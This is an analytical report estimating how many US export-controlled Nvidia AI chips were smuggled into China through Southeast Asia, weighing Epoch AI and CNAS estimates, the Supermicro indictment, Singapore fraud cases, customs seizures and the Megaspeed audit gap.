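# Estimating how many export-controlled AI chips reach China through third countries

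## What do the US controls forbid, and what counts as a leaked chip?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Most of these chips are graphics processors (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia, and AI developers use thousands of them to train and run large models. Many have reached China anyway through Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Taiwan and other places. Nobody publishes a count, so researchers estimate one from court cases, press investigations, trade statistics and what Chinese developers disclose. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI estimated the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025. One H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, measured by its speed at dense 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch gives a 90% probability that the true total is between 290,000 and 1.6 million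 H100e.

Any estimate of the total depends on which chips count as leaked. Shipping an H100 to China without a licence in 2024 broke US law, but shipping an H800 there in early 2023 did not. An H100 that a Chinese company rents in a Malaysian data centre never enters China.

### The controls from October 2022 to January 2026

The first rule on AI chips was *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. One of the rule's tests was how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022), a summary by the law firm Covington, gives the threshold as 600 gigabytes per second, effective 21 October 2022. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and its newer H100, so sellers needed a licence to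 ship either to China.

Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its chips for the Chinese market with the link between chips slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia could legally sell them there for about a year. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used H800s for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule set limits on a chip's total processing performance (its arithmetic speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles) and on how densely that performance is packed into the chip. In a securities filing, Nvidia (2023) listed the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090 among the products covered. Nvidia expected the rule to take effect after thirty days,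 which would have given Chinese buyers a month to stock up, but the government soon told the company that it applied at once, as Fox Business reported in *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*.

The 2023 rule also followed the buyer abroad. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China now needed a licence wherever it took delivery, and so did buyers in a list of other countries that included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand were not on the list, and BIS added a licence requirement for them only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In the years between, a server maker could ship H100s to a non-Chinese company in Malaysia without a licence, so long as it did not know that they would travel on to China. (A broader scheme of January 2025,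 the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences for most of the world. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.)

Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It has fewer cores than the H100 but fast memory, so it is well suited to inference (running finished models). It was legal to sell until April 2025, when BIS imposed a licence requirement. (The Congressional Research Service's table of chips gives May, but Epoch and others give April, the date used in Epoch's model of the smuggling market.) The administration reversed itself in July, and in August BIS approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip, the MI308, with 15% of the proceeds going to the US government. By then the obstacle to sales was the Chinese government. China's internet regulator raised security concerns about the H20, the government restricted its import, and in September the regulator effectively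 blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

The last change in the series concerns the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to China in return for a 25% payment to the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, implemented the decision by replacing a "presumption of denial" for license applications with case-by-case review. This applies to chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Some lawyers regard a presumption of denial as effectively a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Under the new rule, a seller's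 shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export.

The presumption of denial still applies to re-exports from third countries and to Chinese-owned buyers abroad, so shipping an H200 from Singapore to Shenzhen without a licence remains illegal.

On 24 February 2026, a Commerce Department official told a House committee that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, despite having permission to do so (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). Nvidia stopped making H200s for Chinese customers while it waited for Beijing to approve imports, and its chief executive announced a restart in mid-March (Institute for Progress, *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer*, 2026).

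Knowing a chip's model is therefore not enough to tell whether it leaked. In 2025, a photograph of an H200 in a Chinese data centre was good evidence of smuggling, but now somebody also has to show when and how the chip arrived.

| Chip | Generation | H100e per chip | Legal to sell to buyers in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Ampere | 0.32 | Until October 2022 |
| A800 | Ampere | 0.32 | Until October 2023 |
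| H100 | Hopper | 1 | Until October 2022 |
| H800 | Hopper | 1 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | Hopper | Well below 1 | Until April 2025; under licence since that summer |
| H200 | Hopper | 1 | Under licence since January 2026 |
| B200 | Blackwell | 2.5 | Never |

### Four channels, of which most estimates count one

The simplest channel is legal purchase, in which a Chinese company buys whatever chips the rules allow at the time, such as H800s in 2023 or H20s in 2024. Smuggling means physically moving a controlled chip into China without the required licence.

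With remote access, a Chinese company uses chips that stay in a data centre outside China. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export under its regulations, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Until the rule of November 2026, a Malaysian company could generally buy H100s and rent them to a Chinese developer, although a Chinese-owned subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence to buy the same chips. End-use restrictions and sanctions lists still applied, and Morrison Foerster says BIS now makes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of some earlier arrangements.

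The remaining channel involves Huawei's own AI processors, the Ascend series, rather than Nvidia chips. US rules bar foreign factories that rely on American technology from making them. According to the Congressional Research Service, Huawei got around this by using other design firms as customers of record at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires a factory to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled AI chip until someone shows otherwise.

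Epoch counts only smuggled chips, and says it leaves out remote access because the practice was mostly lawful. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also counts smuggled chips separately from other sources of Chinese computing power. Its median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 therefore excludes Ascends from TSMC and legally sold H20s.

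The narrow count is also more practical, because a smuggled chip has one location and one owner at any moment, while rented capacity can change users by the hour. A data centre may serve a Chinese customer this month and an Indonesian one the next. But it is hard for outsiders to tell smuggled chips from those rented out abroad. In one of the two smuggling routes that CNAS models, a front company sets up a real cloud business in a third country, buys servers in bulk and re-exports only some of them. The remaining servers may be doing lawful work for Chinese customers, and import records don't distinguish them from the ones that left.

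The number of smuggled chips is the right measure of how well the United States enforces its rules, but it understates how much computing power Chinese developers can use, because they can also use chips remotely. An estimate of that computing power has to include remote access.

### From Nvidia to the Chinese buyer

Indictments and press investigations describe much the same path. Nvidia sells processors to a server maker, such as Supermicro or Dell, which builds them into complete machines. This stage is well documented because both companies keep ordinary commercial records of what they sold and to whom, but outsiders rarely see those records unless a prosecutor quotes them.

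The server maker then sells to a distributor or cloud company in a third country. The goods cross a border openly, so customs offices record them, and someone can visit the stated buyer's address. One broker's $120 million order was big enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff.

An intermediary then moves the servers to China, and this step leaves the least public evidence. That evidence tends to surface late, when prosecutors bring charges or an inspector finds fewer chips on a site than its owner imported. In the largest case so far, against employees of Supermicro, the indictment that made it public came long after BIS put a hold on shipments to the suspect customer. Any count for a recent year is bound to miss cases that investigators already know about.

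Inside China the chips become visible again, because reselling them breaks no Chinese law and sellers want customers to find them. CNAS researchers searched three online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Reporters have interviewed brokers and seen sales contracts. The final buyer may also reveal the chips by saying what hardware it trained a model on.

Evidence from the early part of this path is about diversion, which means redirecting a chip from its declared buyer or destination towards a forbidden one. A diverted chip may not have arrived there. The Supermicro indictment alleges that $2.5 billion of servers went to a pass-through company. The only amount it explicitly says reached China is $510 million worth, but other passages say that most of the pass-through company's servers went there. Epoch allows for between half and all of the $2.5 billion having reached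 China.

Evidence from China has a different weakness, because the chips in a Shenzhen showroom may already be listed in an American indictment. Adding the two kinds of evidence would count some chips twice, so Epoch makes a separate estimate from each and averages them.

### Chips, dollars and H100-equivalents

CNAS and Epoch both count chips, but Epoch's headline figures are in H100 equivalents (H100e) because the mix of chips has changed so much that a simple count is misleading. Epoch's case table lists 60 A100s as 19 H100e, or 0.32 each. The roughly 80,000 chips in the Supermicro case convert to 141,000 H100e. Half of them are B200s and the rest are treated as equal to an H100, so each B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e.

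The Blackwell figure of 2.5 is a little high by another calculation. The Institute for Progress calculates that making 100,000 H200s uses memory that could have gone into about 75,000 B200s, and that the United States thereby gives up 1.7 times the processing performance it exports. This implies that a B200 has about 2.3 times the processing performance of an H200, which does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100. Using 2.3 instead of 2.5 lowers the Supermicro total from 141,000 H100e to about 132,000, which is a small error compared with others in this field.

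The distortion is larger for the H20. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 rule. Epoch converts these to only 220,000 H100e, or roughly $80,000 per H100e. Buyers were paying for memory bandwidth, which H100e ignores. H100e is a fair guide to training capacity, but it understates what an H20 can do when serving a finished model to users.

Many allegations give a dollar value, so estimating the number of chips requires a price per chip. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of smuggled AI chips entered China between April and July 2025. Epoch assumes that 55% of them were B200s. Elsewhere, its table lists 10,000 H100s at $250 million, or $25,000 each at the manufacturer's price. Combined with that price, the Supermicro figures imply about $37,500 for a B200. The average chip in the Financial Times mix would then cost about $32,000, so $1 billion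 would buy about 31,000 chips. At 1.83 H100e each, that is about 57,000 H100e.

But the $1 billion is what the chips sold for in China, where Epoch puts resale prices at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. At 1.5 times the manufacturer's price, $1 billion buys about 21,000 chips, or 38,000 H100e. At double the manufacturer's price, it buys 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100e, which is half as many as at the manufacturer's price.

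Epoch's own entry for this case is about 24,000 chips and 44,000 H100e. That implies a markup of only about 1.3, below the range Epoch states, so the entry may be somewhat too high, although the total was "more than" $1 billion, which would allow for more chips. Markups on real orders vary just as much. In one order, about 2,000 H100s with a manufacturer's value of $50 million sold for $103 million. In another, 4,800 H100s with a manufacturer's value of $180 million sold for $230 million, a markup of less than a third. The second order also comes to $37,500 per H100 before any markup, 50% more than in the other cases, perhaps because the sum covers whole servers.

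A flow is the number of chips added in a period, and a stock is the number held at a date. CNAS's 140,000 is a flow of chips for 2024. Epoch's 660,000 is a cumulative total in H100e at the end of 2025, with no deduction for chips that have since failed. Because the two figures measure different quantities, the almost fivefold gap between them overstates their disagreement. For 2024 alone, Epoch's median is 169,000 chips, about a fifth above CNAS's.

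The unit also changes how fast smuggling appears to grow. Epoch's median estimate rose from 169,000 smuggled chips in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, an increase of two thirds. In H100e, it tripled from 159,000 to 480,000 because about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

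## How many chips can be counted in court cases, seizures and press investigations?

Epoch AI compiled a list of public smuggling allegations from 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and press investigations, and left out attempts it knew had failed. The list totals about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). That is a little over two fifths of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025.

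Two cases account for 89% of the list's total in H100e and 83% of its chips. Employees of Supermicro, a Californian server maker, are accused of diverting about 141,000 H100e. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported chips totaling 111,000 H100e that Nvidia's auditors could not find.

| Case | Chips | H100e | Evidence and status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 | US indictment; one guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, two at large |
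| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | Press reports; the company denies smuggling |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 | Fraud charges in Singapore; chief executive pleads not guilty |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 | Fraud charge in Singapore |
| "Mike" | 4,800 | 4,800 | Broker's account to reporters |
| "William" | 2,400 | 2,400 | Broker's account to reporters |
| Leslie Zhou | 2,000 | 2,000 | Broker's account to reporters |
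| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Plea deal in the United States |
| ALX Solutions | 1,600 | 1,600 | US prosecution |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | 126 | US prosecution |
| A Shenzhen merchant and a college student | 66 | 21 | Press reports |

(The rows' sums differ slightly from Epoch's totals, presumably because Epoch rounded the larger ones.) Without the top two rows, only about 28,000 H100e remain.

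### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom they call a "fixer". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang had executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, order servers as though for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The defendants and Company-1 allegedly prepared false documents for Supermicro that named Company-1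 as the end user.

Company-1 bought the $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The $510 million worth that prosecutors explicitly say reached China went there between late April and mid-May 2025. At Epoch's average price and mix of chips for the case, that is about 16,000 chips or 29,000 H100e, a fifth of the row in the table. For the other four fifths, the indictment contains only a general statement that Company-1 could not store or use so many servers and that most of them went to China.

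The figure of 80,000 chips is a conversion from $2.5 billion, at about $31,000 a chip. Megaspeed paid an average of at least $34,000 for its Nvidia hardware, and at that price the same sum buys 74,000 chips. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty about how many chips arrived.

The defendants' alleged efforts to deceive inspectors also suggest a large number of chips. Prosecutors say they set out thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working replicas, in a warehouse that Supermicro's compliance staff audited in August 2025. Prosecutors also say that before a visit by the Commerce Department, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto some of the same dummies. If each dummy replaced a server that had already left, and each server held the usual eight chips, then 2,000 dummies would mean 16,000 missing chips. This happens to match the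 number implied by the $510 million, although "thousands" could mean many more than 2,000.

Bloomberg's sources identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok firm with a key role in Thailand's national AI effort, and said Alibaba was one of several final customers (published in The Star as *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand*, 2026). The indictment names neither company. US authorities had not publicly accused either of wrongdoing when Quartz (2026) covered the story, and Alibaba denied any business relationship with Supermicro or OBON.

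If Company-1 is OBON, this one little-known company would have needed a large part of Thailand's data-centre capacity to run the servers there. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS estimate, points out that $2.5 billion worth of servers would need more than 100 megawatts, while the whole country has a few hundred (Grunewald (2026), *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). This makes it hard to believe that the servers stayed in Thailand, though it cannot show where they went.

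Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw resigned his posts the day after his arrest and pleaded not guilty, as Fortune (2026) reported. Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. On 8 December prosecutors added a defendant, the Chinese businessman Shuwei "Sam" Shao. Shao and Chang are at large, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

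Sun's plea is strong evidence that the conspiracy existed but much weaker evidence for the figure of 80,000 chips, because conspiracy is a crime whatever the quantity. A jury could convict Liaw without deciding how many servers reached China.

### The smaller cases

The next two rows of the table come from Singapore, where the charges are for lying to suppliers, not for breaking US export law. Prosecutors accuse officers of the Aperia group, a cloud business, of falsely telling Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers bought from them. The alleged fraud on Dell ran from November 2023 to February 2025 and is part of an investigation of 22 people and companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026).

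In July 2026 prosecutors brought more charges, some for money laundering, and also charged three Aperia companies (Singapore Police Force, 2026). The group's chief executive, Alan Wei, has pleaded not guilty. Li Ming faces a separate charge. He allegedly told Supermicro in 2023 that its servers were for Luxuriate Your Life, a company he controlled (Singapore Law Watch).

A Singapore court can convict without finding that any chip reached China. The country's home affairs minister said in March 2025 that the servers may contain Nvidia chips, and they went on from Singapore to Malaysia, according to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. Epoch's chip counts for the two Singapore rows also appear to be converted from dollar values, $250 million for Aperia and $140 million for Li, since both work out at exactly $25,000 a chip. At the $37,500 a chip implied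 by one broker's order, the combined count falls from 15,600 chips to 10,400.

The firmest number in the table is Hao Global's 1,776 H100s, which Epoch takes from a plea deal. The deal also supports the belief that these chips reached China. They make up about 1% of all the chips listed. US prosecutors have also brought cases over roughly 1,600 H100s (ALX Solutions) and 400 A100s (Janford Realtor).

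For the remaining chips, about 9,200, the evidence is what brokers told reporters from The Information and other outlets. Each broker described a single order in the thousands. Brokers have a reason to exaggerate, since big orders make them look well connected. But reporters covering the trade have also seen sales contracts and photographs of the chips, and these orders are much smaller than the one prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case.

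### What reporters and researchers found inside China

In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors of controlled chips on online marketplaces and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. The two newspapers probably found many of the same sellers, so the counts support each other, but adding them together would count those sellers twice.

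Estimating how many chips passed through these shops is much harder. Many of the sellers the Journal reported on had dozens of chips a month. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 from him at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. A shop that sells 50 chips a month would take more than three years to sell that many. A few large sellers could therefore account for most of the trade, and a reporter who calls 11 shops out of 100 may well miss them.

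The Financial Times came closer to a total in July 2025, reporting that more than $1 billion of export-controlled chips reached China in the three months when US rules blocked the H20. It found that Nvidia's B200 was the most sought-after model and that one reseller, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million.

The Financial Times's $1 billion figure almost certainly includes some of the chips in the Supermicro indictment. The $510 million worth of servers in the indictment left in the same three months, and the newspaper repeatedly mentioned Supermicro as a maker of the servers on sale. If $510 million is what Supermicro charged, then at Epoch's usual markup those servers sold for between $765 million and $1.02 billion. This one smuggling operation could therefore account for most of the newspaper's figure, though probably not all of it, because the reporters also saw Dell and Asus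 machines. Epoch lists the $1 billion in a separate table of resale evidence and doesn't include it in the 157,000.

Chinese government records identify some final buyers. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit networks, searched procurement documents from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips worth $1.7 million. The chips were part of contracts worth millions of dollars, with suppliers that had no credentials. Most of the buyers have ties to the government and the defence industry.

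C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the available documents mention explicitly. The records are also a poor basis for estimating a total because they come from buyers such as universities, which buy a few chips at a time and publish their tenders. A private AI company can order thousands without publishing anything. A few of the 56 may not have been smuggled, because a chip that is restricted today could have entered China before the rule that covers it took effect. The records do establish that restricted chips were on sale to public institutions years after the controls began.

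C4ADS also used trade data to trace 50 shipments of restricted chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, which would be 360 to 540 chips at $25,000 to $37,500 each. That is less than 1% of the figure in the Supermicro row.

### Customs seizures

Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers with advanced AI chips at Kuala Lumpur's main airport on 15 October 2026, after seizing 72 in June. If each server held eight chips, the two seizures total 816 chips. The October shipment, worth about $12.2 million, was in transit from one Asian country to another with papers describing the servers as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Officials link it to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts. They have not disclosed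 the destination, so it is uncertain whether the chips were bound for China.

The number of chips seized depends on how many smugglers send and what fraction customs officers catch, so we can't work out either from seizures alone. If officers caught half of the chips, 816 seized chips would mean smugglers sent about 1,600. If they caught 0.3%, smugglers would have sent about 270,000, which is close to Epoch's median for 2025.

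A rise in seizures would not show that smuggling had grown either. Malaysia began requiring permits to export or transship American AI chips only in 2025, so officers could not check for them before then. More inspections or a good tip can produce record seizures in a year when smuggling falls. Drug enforcement analysts can compare seizures with surveys of users, but there is no equivalent survey of Chinese data centres.

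The goods are also easy to miss. Thirty servers fit on a few pallets, and the smugglers in the October case needed only a false description to get them into the airport's free trade zone. In the Supermicro case, the servers didn't need to be disguised when they first crossed borders into Southeast Asia, because they had a real purchaser there and proper-looking paperwork that matched what was in the boxes.

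Seized chips do not belong in a count of smuggled chips because they never reached China. They are useful as evidence of smuggling methods, and show that smugglers were still sending whole servers through Malaysian airports in late 2026.

### How far could the tally be wrong?

The two biggest rows may overlap. Epoch treated Supermicro's Company-1 and Megaspeed as separate because reporting suggested that Megaspeed bought directly from Nvidia and from another server maker, Aivres. But the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the Supermicro defendants diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, among others.

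Whether this means double counting depends on who imported the servers. The Megaspeed row covers chips that Megaspeed imported and Nvidia could not find. If Company-1 sent servers straight to Megaspeed's customers in China, they never entered Megaspeed's import records, and the two rows count different chips. If Megaspeed imported some of them first, Epoch has counted those twice. A complete overlap would lower the total by 111,000 H100e, but the reporting on Megaspeed's suppliers makes that unlikely.

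In the same indictment, prosecutors allege that Liaw asked Sun in 2025 to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, with Megaspeed as the real buyer (Inquisitr, *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers*, 2026). If Supermicro delivered them, at eight chips each, they would add more than 8,000 chips to those covered by Company-1's $2.5 billion.

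Some chips may also be counted twice, once from the brokers and once from the export cases. A broker in China who describes a shipment of 2,400 H100s in 2024 might be describing servers that Aperia bought in Singapore. Since the three brokers account for only 9,200 chips, this can't inflate the total by more than about 6%.

False or exaggerated claims could affect the tally far more. A sceptic might count only the $510 million in the Supermicro case, drop Megaspeed entirely, and leave out the two Singapore rows because those charges don't depend on a Chinese destination. The tally would then fall from 282,000 H100e to about 42,000. That is too low for a best guess, since prosecutors say most of Company-1's servers went to China. But it is roughly the total if we include only explicit allegations that a stated number or value of chips reached China.

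Some charges concern chips that may never have left the seller. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged* describes three people who allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company, for shipment to China through Thailand. Prosecutors can bring a conspiracy case based on a plan alone. Adding the value of such orders to a total would count planned shipments as actual ones, so Epoch leaves out attempts known to have failed. When the outcome is unknown, whoever compiles the total has to guess whether the attempt succeeded.

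But public counts miss the cases that nobody outside an investigation knows about, and recent events suggest that these are large. In August 2026, four months after Epoch published its table, Taiwan indicted nine people over exports of AI servers to China, including an Nvidia senior manager and two Supermicro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). Some of those servers may already be in the table.

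A report by The Information, which Grunewald discusses, would change the count more. Two people who know Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former head, told the publication that she had helped arrange shipments through Chinese companies that moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. That is about 1.5 times the total in Epoch's table. Nobody has said how many of these chips are also counted in Megaspeed's purchases, and two anonymous sources are weak evidence for such a large number.

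The table's history gives some idea of how many chips can stay hidden. Bloomberg published its figures for Megaspeed in December 2025, and prosecutors unsealed the Supermicro indictment in March 2026. Before these two disclosures, the same method would have yielded at most about 28,000 H100e, a tenth of the present total, although Company-1 had been buying servers since 2024.

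## Did 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips go to China?

Megaspeed's row in Epoch's table comes from subtracting the chips Nvidia found at the company's sites from the chips the company imported. The Singaporean cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the sites in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them, as Grunewald recounts. Some or all of the other 50,000 may have gone to China, or they may have been in warehouses Nvidia's staff had not yet visited. No published evidence rules out either explanation.

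### Turning the gap into an estimate

Bloomberg took the import total from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). To convert the gap into computing capacity, Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the 50,000 missing chips are B200s. At about 2.5 H100e per Blackwell and 1 per Hopper, 40,000 Blackwells and 10,000 Hoppers equal roughly 110,000 H100e. Epoch's model then lets the amount that reached China vary from zero upwards.

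The subtraction may count chips as missing that arrived after Nvidia's inspections. Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, a Blackwell model, in November 2025, according to Malaysian trade records that Bloomberg obtained. The shipment, worth about $787 million, is described in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia was already announcing the results of its visits by mid-November. If the GB300s arrived after the inspections, the gap shrinks to about 32,000 chips.

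The mix of chips suggests the opposite. More than half of the imports, at least 68,000 chips, were Blackwells, but Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centres. To reach 86,000, they must have counted about 80,000 older chips, yet the import records include at most 68,000. Perhaps the customs data omit some Hoppers, since Bloomberg gives 136,000 as a minimum. In that case, more than 60,000 Blackwells were missing from the data centres, or about 45,000 excluding the November shipment. At 2.5 H100e each, 45,000 Blackwells equal about 112,000 H100e, so Epoch's entry is still a fair measure of what the auditors had not found.

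### Evidence that chips reached China

In late 2024 BIS inspectors found advanced chips still in boxes at a Megaspeed site in Malaysia. BIS took this as a sign that the chips might be going to China, according to *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of a Financial Times investigation. Senator Cotton's office (2025) cites a New York Times report of boxed chips at a Malaysian data centre, probably from the same inspection. But a cloud company that is expanding quickly will also have chips in boxes while it waits for space and power. The boxed chips also can't account for most of the gap, because Megaspeed made most of its purchases after the inspection, in the six weeks before 15 May 2025.

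The Financial Times used company filings and interviews with about a dozen people to trace a supply route that began with Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States put on its export blacklist in March 2023. Inspur's American affiliate, Aivres, was not on the list and could still buy from Nvidia. In the year from December 2024, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate Speedmatrix imported goods from Aivres with a declared value of $4.6 billion. This equals Bloomberg's total for almost three years, so the two figures presumably cover mostly the same goods. The newspaper's sources said that a considerable number of the chips went on to China. They also said that a senior figure in the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate under US sanctions, played a role. The group denies any part in smuggling.

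These sources give a route and a destination but no quantity. People familiar with a related Chinese company similarly told The Information that Megaspeed either kept its chips in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese customers or shipped them into China. Both accounts would be true whether a tenth of the missing chips went to China or all of them did.

Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. This casts doubt on Nvidia's count of 86,000 chips, so the true gap could be larger than 50,000. Possible innocent explanations are that an operator knows its tenant only by an affiliate's name, or that the servers moved after the visit. Nvidia declined to comment on the discrepancy.

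Restricted chips have also turned up at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, who founded Megaspeed. Bloomberg's reporters found records of them in loan documents, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026). One company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged a GB300 rack, which holds 72 chips, as security for a loan. Another, Shanghai Kezhan, listed a GB200 server and 32 servers with H200s at the same site. At eight chips per H200 server, the two companies had at least 330 chips there, less than 1% of the gap.

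It is also doubtful that the GB300 rack came through Megaspeed. The reporters looked up its serial number in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built it, whereas Megaspeed's reported suppliers are Aivres and Nvidia. Gigabyte would not name the first buyer. Shuoyao calls its dealings with Megaspeed ordinary commercial cooperation. Still, the filings show that someone got Blackwells to a site linked to Megaspeed's founder. They also cast more suspicion on Megaspeed's claim, in a 2024 investor presentation, that it had built the largest computing cluster of any Nvidia Cloud Partner (Nvidia's label for approved cloud companies) in an unnamed "specific area".

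### Who owns Megaspeed?

C4ADS found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. The company began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese games business. 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company that Alice Huang controlled, and in November 2023 that company sold it to a shell company owned by a Singaporean, Tan Yong Pong. Four days later Megaspeed became an Nvidia Cloud Partner, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025). It ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and later imported Nvidia hardware worth about 800 times as much. Nvidia says that Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders and that its owners run it entirely from outside China.

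Megaspeed's ownership matters a great deal to whether it broke the law, but is much weaker evidence of where the chips are. If its real headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, the sellers needed a licence to deliver any of the 136,000 chips, even those that never left Malaysia. But a Chinese company that wanted to use Nvidia chips in Malaysia would have as much reason to hide behind a Singaporean owner as one that meant to ship them to China.

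Megaspeed's lack of cash may have an explanation that doesn't involve smuggling. Alibaba reportedly lent the company money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. If Alibaba planned to rent the chips, it would want them running in a data centre. Chips secretly sent to China would be worth little to Alibaba as collateral unless it was also the buyer there.

### Evidence that the chips stayed in Southeast Asia

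Megaspeed denies smuggling. In a statement on 23 December 2025, it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its sites over six months and confirmed there was no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Malaysia's ministry said that month it had seen no clear evidence of violations. BIS has published no such finding, and the US criminal investigation was still open eleven months later.

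Megaspeed's rental business is real. Nanos, Nishball and Patel, in *MegaSpeed*, a review for the research firm SemiAnalysis, say they have tracked a massive build-out in Malaysia with Alibaba as the main customer. They could not get access to test Megaspeed's cloud service, but a company that rents most of its machines to one large tenant doesn't need to offer them to the public. Megaspeed's largest site belonged to Bridge Data Centres, which had set aside 68.4 megawatts for the company.

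Megaspeed also had a lawful reason to own more chips than it could install. Its buying rush in spring 2025 ended just as the AI Diffusion Rule was due to require permits for chip exports to Southeast Asia. Any company that expected to need chips later had good reason to buy them before that date and store them. But storing them would have been expensive, because uninstalled chips earn no rent and lose value as newer models come out. At Megaspeed's average price, 50,000 chips cost about $1.7 billion, and most of the Blackwells had arrived more than six months before Bloomberg published its findings.

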